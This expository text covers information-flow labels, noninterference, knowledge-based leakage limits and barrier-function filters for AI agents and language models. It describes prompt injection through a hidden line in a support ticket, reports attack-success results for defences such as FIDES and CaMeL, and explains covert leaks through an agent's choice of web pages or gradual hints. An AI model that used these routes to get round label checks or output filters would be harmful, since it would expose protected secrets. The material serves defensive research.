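The benefit comes from what the owners learn between stages. If a reviewer notices that the summary gives away a dangerous step, five people know it, and the owners can still stop. But the margin cannot increase during the review, and it takes no account of who the recipients are, so one dishonest reviewer could defeat it. The count also has to include attempted deliveries. Kravchenko and colleagues note that their log misses actions that succeed without the tool reporting success, such as an email that arrives after the mail program has reported a failure.

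An embargo widens the label on a fixed date or after a specified event. For example, the old database password can become public once the company has changed it. For message B, it's much harder to name a date by which the protocol will be harmless.

A US executive order of June 2, 2026 asks AI developers for a form of staged release. Developers would voluntarily share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that certain operators of critical infrastructure are also meant to get early access, and that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. A longer period gives the first group more time to find problems while the developer can still act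 on them, but it also delays access for everyone else.

### Where labels come from

So far we have taken the labels as given. Somebody has to decide that only twelve people may read the protocol, based on a forecast of what everyone else would do with it.

The US system for classified documents bases each label on an explicit forecast of harm. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines three levels by the damage to national security that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: damage for "Confidential", serious damage for "Secret", and exceptionally grave damage for "Top Secret". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, one of which covers weapons of mass destruction. Because the label records the official's forecast, a clerk or a program can enforce it without knowing anything about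 foreign armies.

The order has several provisions for stored forecasts that go out of date. Every label carries a date or event after which the information automatically becomes public, as with an embargo. The default is 10 years and the usual maximum is 25, with exceptions for confidential human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. People with access who think a label is wrong may challenge it, and the order requires agencies to protect them from retribution. Officials may not use a label to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment.

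A leak doesn't automatically remove a label. Keeping the label makes sense if repeating the secret confirms it or spreads it further, but it also means the label no longer measures the damage another disclosure would do.

Under the order, an official who has significant doubt about whether to classify something must not classify it, and one who has significant doubt about the level must use the lower one. A specification for a dangerous machine would normally do the opposite. The order favours openness on the grounds that secrecy can harm democratic government and the free flow of information. An author who labels messages also has to choose a default for doubtful cases, and the right one probably differs between passwords, which hardly anyone needs to see, and research, which is of little use if nobody reads it.

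### The H5N1 papers

A dispute over two papers on bird flu shows how people make such forecasts and can disagree about them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a manuscript describing mutations that let the H5N1 virus pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended publishing both papers without certain details. In the terms used here, it proposed a public label for the main finding and a narrower one for the methods. The advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

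In late March 2012 the board reversed itself. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision. By then the members had received revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing.

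The majority concluded that the papers did not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutated viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. The minority concluded that Fouchier's revised manuscript was "immediately and directly enabling", since his viruses appeared to be about as pathogenic as the original strain. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along different paths, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The eighteen people had the same documents but reached opposite forecasts, and a label with only the word "publish" would not have recorded that disagreement.

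The board's options also depended on which audiences it could reach. It wanted to give the sensitive details only to people with a legitimate need for them. CTV News reported that if the details had been redacted, US export-control law would have made it impossible to share them at all, and that one member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. The board could write a label naming only the people with a legitimate need, but nobody could lawfully deliver the details to them, so the practical choice was between releasing the details to everybody and to almost nobody. That probably changed some votes. An author who labels message B for twelve people should first check that a secure channel to those twelve exists.

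### Enforcing labels on AI agents

Several research groups now enforce labels on AI agents, which read emails and files and then act through tools. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. In the setting of message A, a support ticket might contain a hidden line telling the assistant to send the password to an outside address. The model may well obey, but a check between the model and the email tool blocks the call because the outside address is not in the password's label.

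Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system of this kind, at Microsoft. It attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trusted, and ordinary code checks them before each tool call. Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything it has read. A single untrusted email could therefore block most later actions, so FIDES keeps untrusted text in named variables that the planning model can pass to tools without seeing the contents. If the planning model needs a summary of that text, a separate, isolated model without tools writes it.

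FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without label checks, excluding cases that the benchmark scored wrongly, and none succeeded with the checks on. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent (Costa and colleagues) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
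|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the plain agent's completion rate from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and widened FIDES's lead over the plain agent with the checks.

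CaMeL, a system from about the same time, is stricter. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, a second model without tools processes untrusted data, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but its plan cannot depend on what the agent finds along the way, which rules out requests such as "do whatever my to-do list says".

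If a person can approve a blocked action, the task need not fail. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tell the model the label rules so that it can take them into account when planning. With o3-mini, their agent completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES for a similar completion rate.

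Kravchenko and colleagues report the smallest drop in task completion so far. When a check fails, their system looks for a permitted way to continue, such as asking an authority to approve that one call, or having a temporary copy of the agent read the restricted material and return only an answer in a fixed format. In Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multistep office scenarios, the system completed 88% to 90% of tasks with three 2026 models, and no attacks succeeded. Without enforcement, the agents completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, and 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. The researchers left out AgentDojo, partly because current models already resist its attacks without any defence. No attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded episodes across their two benchmarks, but those episodes reuse 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent trials.

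These figures measure resistance to attackers, but a release specification also has to cover honest mistakes. Under the policy that Kolluri and colleagues use, an outgoing message passes if every recipient is entitled to the data *or* if the agent decided to send it without any influence from untrusted text. The second condition lets users share their own secrets on purpose. It would also let the assistant send a password to the wrong contractor after confusing two names, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision. To prevent the 10 misdirected emails in the earlier example, a specification has to require the first condition every time, which means more interruptions.

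AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues also had to supply them. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and marked as untrusted every field that some attack in the benchmark used. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. FIDES also treats whatever the user types as public unless told otherwise. If an administrator types the database password into the request, FIDES labels it public, and the rule about readers doesn't limit who the assistant can send it to.

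### What labels miss

Labels follow information from its source, so they do little to stop harmful text whose sources are all public. Message C, the attack on the software maintainer, passes the label check because everyone is entitled to read it. A version of message B that a capable model assembled from published papers would pass too, because Denning's rule labels a combination of public items as public. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something new, but a person has to notice that they do. Kravchenko and colleagues treat data from unlabelled tools as unknown and block its release until something establishes a label. That protects a database someone forgot to label, but it doesn't help with harmful text that the model composes from correctly labelled public material.

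As long as the text stays inside the system, a summary inherits its source's label whatever words it uses. The executive order similarly requires people who summarise classified documents to carry the markings forward. This protection ends when somebody reads the protocol on paper and types the main steps into a chat window, where they count as new, public text. A filter that searches for known phrases may catch a copied sentence, but Kravchenko and colleagues note that such filters remain vulnerable to paraphrase.

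The drawback of this robustness is that harmless text inherits labels too. An agent that has read the protocol can't tell an outsider that the meeting is at three. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to language models processing everything in their context as one stream, which makes it hard to tell which part influenced which word. One remedy is declassification, in which someone with the authority widens a label. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of their agent because whether private data may go out depends so much on the situation that they preferred to ask a person about each message.

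An agent can also leak information through its choices, even if it copies no text. Denning's example is a program that sets $b$ to 0 only if $a$ is 0, so anyone who sees $b$ may learn something about $a$. An agent could leak a password the same way by choosing which public web pages to visit. An eight-character password drawn from 64 symbols contains 48 bits, and each choice among 16 pages reveals four of them, so twelve visits would be enough. FIDES does not prevent this, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises it for this. Costa and colleagues reply in effect that a stronger guarantee would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret. Judging such leaks requires a definition based on what an observer can infer.

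Finally, authorised readers can pass information on. Labels can travel with data between AI agents if both sides enforce them, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists keeping restrictions in force across agents as one of the field's concerns. However, a contractor's private mailbox does not enforce labels. If the contractor forwards message A to a friend, the assistant's record $W_t$ does not change and the state still counts as safe, even though someone without clearance now has the password.

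## Marking a leak by what an observer can infer

Suppose the company's assistant emails an outsider that the database will be down for maintenance at four o'clock. If it would send the same email whatever the password was, the email reveals nothing about the password. But if it chose four because the password starts with a 4, an outsider who knows how it chooses has learned the first character. The email and its entry in the record of releases are identical in both cases, so to tell whether anything leaked, we have to ask what the assistant would have written if the password had been different.

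### Comparing runs with different secrets

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, based a definition on this comparison and called it noninterference. As Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate it, users with low clearance must see the same things even if someone deletes every command given by users with high clearance. For a stored secret, the matching rule compares two values of the secret. Let $o(x,s)$ be everything an outsider sees when the public inputs are $x$ and the secret is $s$. Noninterference then requires

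$$o(x,s) = o(x,s') \quad \text{for all } x, s, s'.$$

A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" applies to each run separately, so a monitor can enforce it by watching one run. Noninterference applies to the whole set of runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system could produce. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Another of their examples is a one-second limit on the average response time over all runs, which a single slow run doesn't necessarily break.

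Methods built on unsafe states can still handle secrecy if we run two copies of the system side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and treat the pair as one larger system. The unsafe set contains every pair in which the outsider has seen different things from the two copies. If one copy of the assistant holds the code 4827 and announces maintenance at four, while the other holds 5827 and announces it at five, the pair has entered the unsafe set. Staying out of the unsafe set is an ordinary safety property of the pair, so the step-by-step argument that Lamport used for his buffer applies again. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that a safety hyperproperty reduces to a safety property of $k$ copies if at most $k$ runs are enough to expose any violation. The combined system has a larger state space, since a system with a million states becomes a pair with a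 million million.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies may write different emails even when they hold the same password. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) describes a system that chooses between two public outputs regardless of the secret. Strict comparison rejects this system even though it leaks nothing. A weaker rule, generalised noninterference, requires only that every public output possible with one secret is also possible with every other. That rule ignores probabilities, so an assistant would satisfy it even if it opened with "Dear" 99% of the time when the password starts with a 4 and 1% of the time otherwise.

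Giving both copies the same random numbers removes this problem, because any remaining difference must come from the secret. But a language model with the password in its prompt may still vary its wording slightly when the password changes, even if no reader could infer the password from the wording. Keeping the password away from the model is more dependable. The model that writes to outsiders could work with a dummy password, and ordinary code could insert the real one only in mail to people entitled to it.

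Checking an over-approximate model works for physical systems but can fail for noninterference. A sound over-approximation of a car allows everything the real car can do, so if the model never enters the unsafe set, neither does the car. Clarkson and Schneider give a counterexample for secrets, in which a modelled system randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the model satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A real system that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the model forbids, but it leaks everything. The model satisfies the rule only because it includes runs in which the output doesn't depend on the secret. Clarkson and Schneider prove that safety hyperproperties, including the strict comparison of pairs, still hold when runs are removed. Generalised noninterference can fail when runs are removed,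 so a specification author who relies on an over-approximate world model should use the strict rule.

### The observer's knowledge as part of the state

Noninterference is too strict for message A, which is meant to give the contractor the password. Even a login page violates it, because a visitor whose guess is rejected learns that the password is something else. An author who wants to allow some disclosure needs to track how much the observer has learned.

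Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, represent an observer's knowledge as the set of secret values consistent with what the observer has seen, so a smaller set means the observer knows more. Their example is a program that publishes the sum of two secret numbers. If both numbers are single digits and the sum is 10, the set shrinks from 100 pairs to nine, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). Askarov and Sabelfeld prove that the set can only stay the same or shrink as the observer sees more, and that a program satisfies noninterference exactly when the set never shrinks.

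Their own rule, gradual release, lets the set shrink only at points where the program deliberately releases something. Under this rule the assistant may send the contractor the password, and sending it again is not a new leak because the contractor's knowledge doesn't change. The rule also covers leaks through silence. Suppose the assistant releases a security officer's phone number only if somebody has broken into the database. The number may be harmless, but a customer who doesn't receive it learns there has been no break-in. Gradual release rejects this program because whether the release happens depends on a secret.

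What gradual release doesn't control is the amount. A program that deliberately publishes the whole secret passes, because the rule restricts where releases happen and not what they contain. To limit the amount, we can put the threshold in the unsafe set. Let $V_t$ be the set of values that remain possible at time $t$, and let $m$ be the smallest number that the author is willing to leave. Then

$$U = \{\, V : |V| < m \,\}, \qquad h(V) = \log_2 |V| - \log_2 m.$$

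The margin $h$ is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. It shrinks as the danger grows, so it can be used as a warning, whereas the margin for the record of releases was zero until it failed. No later message can restore $h$, because an observer keeps what they have learned about a fixed secret. The company can restore it only by changing the password, and only if the old password gives no clue to the new one. Changing 4827 to 4828, for example, would probably restore very little.

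### Counting what remains of a four-digit code

A code picked at random from 0000 to 9999 carries $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. An observer who learns the first digit still has 1,000 codes to choose from, so about 10 bits remain. The chance of guessing the code on the first try rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Yes/no questions can do more damage. Asking whether the code is below 5000 halves the possibilities whatever the answer is, and the observer can keep halving what remains. Thirteen answers can distinguish at most $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ of the 10,000 possible codes, but fourteen are enough to identify any of them because they can distinguish up to 16,384.

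| Yes/no answers received | Most codes that can remain | Chance of a correct first guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 1 in 625 |
| 7 | 79 | 1 in 79 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 14 | 1 | certain |

If the author sets $m = 1{,}000$, the margin starts at about 3.3 bits. Three answers that each halve the number of possible codes leave 1,250 codes and a margin of 0.3 bits, so the assistant must refuse the fourth question.

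Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013) built a system that works this way, described in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*. It keeps a probability distribution for what the person asking believes about the secret, and refuses any query that could raise that person's knowledge above a threshold. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* apply the idea to a bank account, where one policy is that no outsider may know the exact amount of a transaction with more than 0.01% certainty. For a random four-digit code, that threshold would rule out any informative answer, because a blind guess already has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

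The words "could raise" matter because refusals also carry information (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim 2013, *Denials leak information*). Suppose an outsider asks, "Is the code 4827?" and the assistant refuses only when a truthful answer would reveal too much. It can safely say no to every wrong code, so the outsider can infer from a refusal that 4827 is correct. The assistant therefore has to refuse whenever at least one possible answer would cross the threshold, regardless of which answer is true.

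The strict rule forbids a login page, because the page shows whether each code entered is correct, and a "yes" would leave only one possibility. An author who needs a login page has to limit the probability of crossing the threshold instead. If the account locks after three attempts, a stranger who knows nothing about the code gets in with probability 3 in 10,000.

A specification that instead limits the average number of bits leaked can miss a serious leak. For example, a faulty assistant might publish the code if it ends in 0 and otherwise publish only that it does not. Nine times out of ten, 9,000 codes remain, so the observer's average uncertainty is $0.9 \times \log_2 9{,}000 \approx 11.8$ bits and the average leak is only about 1.5 bits. Revealing the first digit leaks more, 3.3 bits, but gives an observer only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the code, compared with about 1 in 10 with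 the faulty assistant. For a password, the chance of a correct guess is therefore the better measure.

The right threshold also depends on how quickly the observer can test guesses. The eight-character password in the earlier example had 48 bits, and the agent leaked four of them with each choice of web page. After six visits, 24 bits remain, or about 16.8 million possible passwords. Trying all of them through a login page that accepts ten attempts an hour would take about 190 years. An observer with a stolen file that allows a million guesses a second would need about 17 seconds.

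### How harmless answers add up in message A

Suppose the password in message A is a four-digit code, and a caller claiming to be the contractor asks the assistant for help remembering it. The assistant won't read out the code, but it gives some hints to be helpful.

| Hint | Codes that remain | Chance of a correct first guess |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| all four digits are different | 5,040 | 1 in 5,040 |
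| it is an even number | 2,520 | 1 in 2,520 |
| it starts with a 4 | 224 | 1 in 224 |
| it is higher than last month's code, 4800 | 49 | 1 in 49 |

The first two hints reveal one bit each, and the last reveals about two. None of them contains the code, so a filter that searches outgoing mail for it would pass all three. With $m = 1{,}000$, the assistant could give the first two hints but would have to refuse the third, since fewer than 1,000 codes would remain whatever the code's first digit was. Emailing the code to the wrong address would have cut the number of possible codes from 10,000 to one in a single step. The definition therefore covers both a code sent by mistake and one leaked gradually through hints.

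People's identities leak in the same way. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* cites one finding that postal code, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of Americans in the 1990 census, and another that put the figure at 63% for 2000. Most people would tell a stranger any one of these facts. Withholding only the sensitive item may not protect it. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* studies databases in which an observer can work out the missing answer from the remaining ones by using known relations between the data. If everyone in the company knows that codes follow the pattern "floor, then room number", telling a caller where the server room is gives away the code.

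Keeping count requires a program that calculates which secrets remain possible after each answer. For yes/no questions about whole-number secrets, *Anosy* (2022) generates these calculations automatically, along with computer-checked proofs that they are correct. It approximates the remaining values with ranges. To guarantee that at least 1,000 codes remain, the program must never overestimate how many do. Over-approximating is the cautious choice for a car's position, but here it could allow an answer that leaves too few codes.

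### Barrier certificates for opacity

Counting works for a code because the possible values form a finite list. For systems that move continuously, control theorists have connected secrecy to barrier functions more directly. They usually aim for opacity, which requires that an observer can never be certain that the secret is true. Outsiders can learn confidential facts from an access policy by testing which requests succeed. Becker (2012) compared opacity with noninterference for such policies and found opacity more general and useful.

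In *Verification of Approximate Opacity via Barrier Certificates*, Liu and Zamani (2021) consider a system that moves in discrete time steps and whose secret is where it started. The observer knows the equations of motion and sees an output, but cannot distinguish outputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other. The system is opaque if, for every run from a secret starting state, some run from a non-secret starting state has outputs within $\delta$ of the first run's outputs at every step.

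As with noninterference, the proof uses two copies. One copy starts in a secret state $x$ and the other in a non-secret state $\hat{x}$, with outputs at most $\delta$ apart. A pair is unsafe if its outputs are more than $\delta$ apart. Liu and Zamani look for a function $B(x,\hat{x})$ that is at most some value $\underline{\epsilon}$ on all the starting pairs and at least some larger value $\overline{\epsilon}$ on all the unsafe ones. They also require that for every pair and every input $u$ to the secret copy, there is an input $\hat{u}$ to the other copy with

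$$B\big(f(x,u),\, f(\hat{x},\hat{u})\big) \le B(x,\hat{x}).$$

Since $B$ starts low and never rises, the pair cannot reach the unsafe set. (The signs are reversed from the braking car example, where the barrier function had to stay non-negative.) The non-secret copy's inputs can be chosen to imitate the secret copy, because secrecy requires only that some innocent journey look the same to the observer.

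Their main example is a van on a single-lane road ten units long. The secret is that it started in the first unit, which might contain a bank or a hospital. The observer sees its position to within $\delta = 1$. A van that starts at 0.4 can be confused with one that starts at 1.2 and copies every acceleration, because the two stay 0.8 apart. Liu and Zamani used standard optimisation software to find a certificate for the whole system. Apart from some small terms, it is $0.92$ times the squared gap in position plus $0.23$ times the squared gap in speed. For two vans at rest one unit apart, its value is just under 1, the highest allowed at the start. No smaller $\delta$ would work, because a van starting at 0 is at least 1 away from any van starting outside the first unit.

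Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that a system leaks, so Liu and Zamani give a different certificate for proving leaks. They apply it to two heated rooms, where the secret is whether the first room started above 21.5 °C, which could mean people had gathered there. The observer sees only the second room's temperature, to within one degree. They report that the secret leaks, but their equations seem to imply the opposite. If the non-secret copy uses the same heater settings, the largest temperature difference between the copies shrinks by more than 5% at every step, so readings that start within a degree of each other stay that close. Their printed conditions also compare temperatures in the first room, which the observer can't see. Software that searches for a certificate takes the unsafe set as given, so it can't detect that the set compares the wrong quantities.

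The computation needs equations of motion and regions that polynomials can describe, which suits vehicles and heaters better than text. *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) also notes that existing work covers mainly particular kinds of opacity, such as secrecy of the starting state, and that nobody had yet identified suitable barrier conditions for the general kind. Emails also make $\delta$ hard to choose. A distant observer struggles to distinguish two positions a metre apart, but anybody can distinguish "the code is 4827" from "the code is 4828", though they differ by only one character. For passwords $\delta$ would have to be zero, which means checking that the texts are identical.

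Opacity also allows an observer to be almost certain. If 999 of every 1,000 vans at some spot have come from the bank, one innocent van is enough to make the system opaque. Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates*, deal with this by using the observer's beliefs as the state. They model a system with a finite list of states and known probabilities of moving between them. Let $b_t(q)$ be the probability that the observer assigns to state $q$ at time $t$, after updating by Bayes' rule on everything seen so far. If $Q_s$ is the set of secret states, the unsafe set is

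$$\mathcal{B}_u = \Big\{\, b : \sum_{q \in Q_s} b(q) > \lambda \,\Big\}.$$

A certificate is then a function of beliefs that is negative on every possible initial belief, positive on the unsafe set, and never increases, whatever the system does. In the paper's example, a competitor watches a company's purchases to work out whether its stock is unusually high or low. The printed initial probabilities add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so the example is more useful for its method than its numbers. The proof was harder once the competitor could also see the time between purchases.

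The secret here is the current stock level, which keeps changing, so old observations go out of date and the observer's confidence can fall again. Changing a password every hour has a similar effect. When the secret changes like this, the margin can recover, as a car's does when it slows down.

Ahmadi and colleagues also explain why, unlike much earlier work, they do not limit an average over time. An average can stay low even if the observer is highly confident at one moment, and one such moment is enough for a thief to learn a password.

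### Prior knowledge, pooling and usefulness

All the figures above assume that the observer starts with no idea of the code. But people often choose dates. If the administrator picked a year between 1950 and 2009 and an outsider guesses that, the outsider has only 60 codes to consider before the assistant writes anything, so a threshold of at least 1,000 possible codes is already breached. Mardziel and colleagues have to assume a probability distribution for what each person who asks already believes about the secret, and their guarantee depends on that assumption.

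The number of possible outputs limits how much a system can improve an observer's average chance of guessing a secret, whatever the observer already knows. If the chance of guessing correctly is $p$ beforehand and the observer then sees one of $n$ possible outputs, the average chance afterwards is at most $np$. This is because the observer can settle on one guess for each output, and each of those $n$ guesses is right with probability at most $p$. For the administrator who picked a year, revealing the last digit raises the chance from 1 in 60 to 1 in 6, the full factor of ten that the bound allows. Noninterference is the extreme case, in which the output doesn't depend on the secret and so reveals nothing about it, whatever the observer already knows. But the bound limits only what the system adds to the observer's knowledge, and an observer who was nearly certain already may need only a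 small addition to learn the secret.

Observers can also compare notes. If the assistant tells one contractor the first two digits and another the last two, each still has 100 codes to choose from, but together they know the code. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* describes a separate belief model for each person who asks, and such models would miss this unless the specification's author merges them. With merged models and a threshold of 1,000, the assistant could give only three halving answers across all observers, rather than three to each. It would also have to remember those answers, but many assistants start each conversation without any record of the last one, while the caller remembers both. Somebody who opens ten accounts would also be counted as ten observers.

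Clarkson and Schneider describe a related system that splits a secret into $k$ pieces, which reveal it only when combined. The system must never output all $k$ pieces, even across different runs. Checking this takes $k$ copies of the system. If the rule has to hold for every possible $k$, no fixed number of copies is enough.

Counting the remaining possibilities also doesn't measure how useful they are to the observer. Suppose a harsher version of message C gives the maintainer's position in a square one kilometre wide, as two three-digit coordinates in metres. There are a million possible positions. A post that gives the first two digits of each coordinate narrows the position to a patch ten metres across. A post that gives the last two digits of each leaves 100 points spread over the whole square, 100 metres apart. Both posts reveal 13.3 bits and leave 100 possibilities, but only the first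 would help somebody who wanted to find the maintainer by tonight.

An author can allow for this by replacing the chance of a correct guess with the gain an observer could expect from the best available action. For a location, that might be the chance of getting within ten metres. For message A, it might be the value of the records the password protects, since a password for an empty test database has as many bits as the one for the payroll. But the author must then list the actions an observer could take and put a value on each.

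Such a list would be very hard to write for message B. A laboratory protocol is not one value drawn from a known set, so there is no obvious number of possibilities to start from. A temperature that takes a few bits to state might save a reader months of failed attempts, while pages of background save no time. Under the definition of knowledge, the observer has also already drawn every conclusion that the available facts support. If the protocol follows from published papers, a summary of it reveals zero bits to that observer, although it could be exactly what a real reader needed.

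## Marking text with learned barrier functions

A biologist could probably tell that message B was dangerous, even if an ideal observer would learn nothing from it, and most people would recognise message C as an attack on a person. These judgements are hard to express as a formula, but a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can learn to imitate them from labelled examples. Since 2024, several research groups have used a classifier's score as a barrier function for a language model, which lets them change the text while the model is still writing it.

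### Filtering one token at a time

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, introduced the idea by comparing a language model to a car that has to avoid an obstacle. A language model writes by repeatedly adding a token, which is a word or part of a word. The state $x$ is the text so far, and the control input is the next token $t$. The function $h(x)$ is the classifier's score, which is non-negative for desirable text and negative for undesirable text. The barrier condition, which limits how fast the margin may shrink, becomes

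$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\, h(x),$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the text with the token added and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A higher $\gamma$ makes the filter stricter.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The filter scores the text that each likely token would produce, sets the probability of any token that fails the condition to zero, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) proves that this is the smallest change to the probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that rules out every failing token. The model then picks a token at random from the new distribution.

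Suppose a model is writing about the maintainer in message C, and a classifier for personal attacks gives the draft "The maintainer's decision was" a score of 0.6. The table shows four possible next words, with invented numbers.

| Next word | Score with the word added | Probability before filtering | After, $\gamma = 0$ | After, $\gamma = 0.2$ | After, $\gamma = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disappointing | 0.70 | 40% | 44% | 57% | 100% |
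| careless | 0.30 | 30% | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| shameful | 0.05 | 20% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| sabotage | −0.20 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With $\gamma = 0$, the filter is an ordinary blocklist, which forbids only words that make the score negative. With $\gamma = 0.7$, it also forbids "careless", because that word would lower the score below $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$.

The safety proof assumes that the initial text $x_0$ has a non-negative score and that every added token meets the condition. After $k$ tokens, the score is then at least $\gamma^k h(x_0)$, which is never negative. The filter may find no permitted token at some step, but the generator can always stop, and the text written by then already has a non-negative score. The proof shows only that the classifier's score stays non-negative, so whether the text is harmless depends entirely on the classifier.

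Miyaoka and Inoue's experiments show that a classifier can score a text as positive when a reader would not. They used Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and required it to write positive text. The barrier was a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". In the 2024 experiment, they reported that all the filtered texts were positive. Yet one text produced with the blocklist included the line "The world is too great and your work is too tiny," addressed to an aspiring researcher.

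In the 2025 experiment, a separate language model rated how positive the texts were, from 0 to 1. Unfiltered texts averaged 0.24, and filtered ones averaged between 0.35 and 0.39 for values of $\gamma$ up to 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, which never lets the classifier's score fall, the average rating rose to 0.66, but the texts included strings such as "#fantastic story. #lovely #fun #easter", as we would expect from Goodhart's law when the classifier's score becomes the target.

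The evidence that barrier filters interfere less than a blocklist is also mixed. In the 2024 experiment, the blocklist rejected about 210 tokens per text, while the barrier filter rejected 138 with $\gamma = 0.2$ and 162 with $\gamma = 0.7$. In the later experiment, the blocklist rejected 368, and barrier filters with $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 0.8 rejected from 299 to 575, with no clear pattern.

The classifier was also trained on whole texts but has to judge unfinished ones. A filter that looks one token ahead may block "You are clumsy" even if the sentence would have gone on to praise the reader's ambition. Miyaoka and Inoue address this by generating several tokens at a time and checking the score only at the end of each block. *RBCBF*, a method presented in 2026, treats a violation at the end of a text as risk that has built up along the way. It corrects the token probabilities and also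 uses rollback, returning to an earlier point in the text and continuing from there.

### Steering the model's hidden state

Scoring many candidate tokens with a separate classifier is slow. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, avoid this with BarrierSteer, which uses the model's hidden state instead of the text. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes for each token at an internal layer, and it reflects both the user's request and the answer so far.

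The barrier is trained on pairs of requests and answers, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe by a person or an automated classifier. The model processes each pair, and its hidden state at every token gets the label of the whole answer. An unsafe answer of 200 tokens therefore supplies 200 unsafe examples, even if its opening sentence is harmless. A small neural network $h$ then learns to give safe states non-negative scores and unsafe states negative ones.

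While the model writes, BarrierSteer checks each new hidden state $z_t$. If the score is negative, it replaces the model's latest step, $z_t - z_{t-1}$, with the closest step $u$ that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_u \; \| u - (z_t - z_{t-1}) \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(z_t) \cdot u + \alpha\, h(z_t) \ge 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla h(z_t)$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The model continues from $z_{t-1} + u$.

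A real hidden state has thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how the correction works. Suppose the score is the first coordinate, and the model moves from $(0.2, 1)$ to $(-0.3, 2)$. The step is $(-0.5, 1)$ and the new score is −0.3. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the condition requires the first coordinate of $u$ to be at least 0.003, so the closest permitted step is $(0.003, 1)$ and the corrected state is $(0.203, 2)$. BarrierSteer has cancelled the movement towards the unsafe region without changing the second coordinate.

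An author can train separate barriers for separate kinds of harm and combine them into one function that never exceeds the lowest of their scores. If the combined score is non-negative, so is every individual score.

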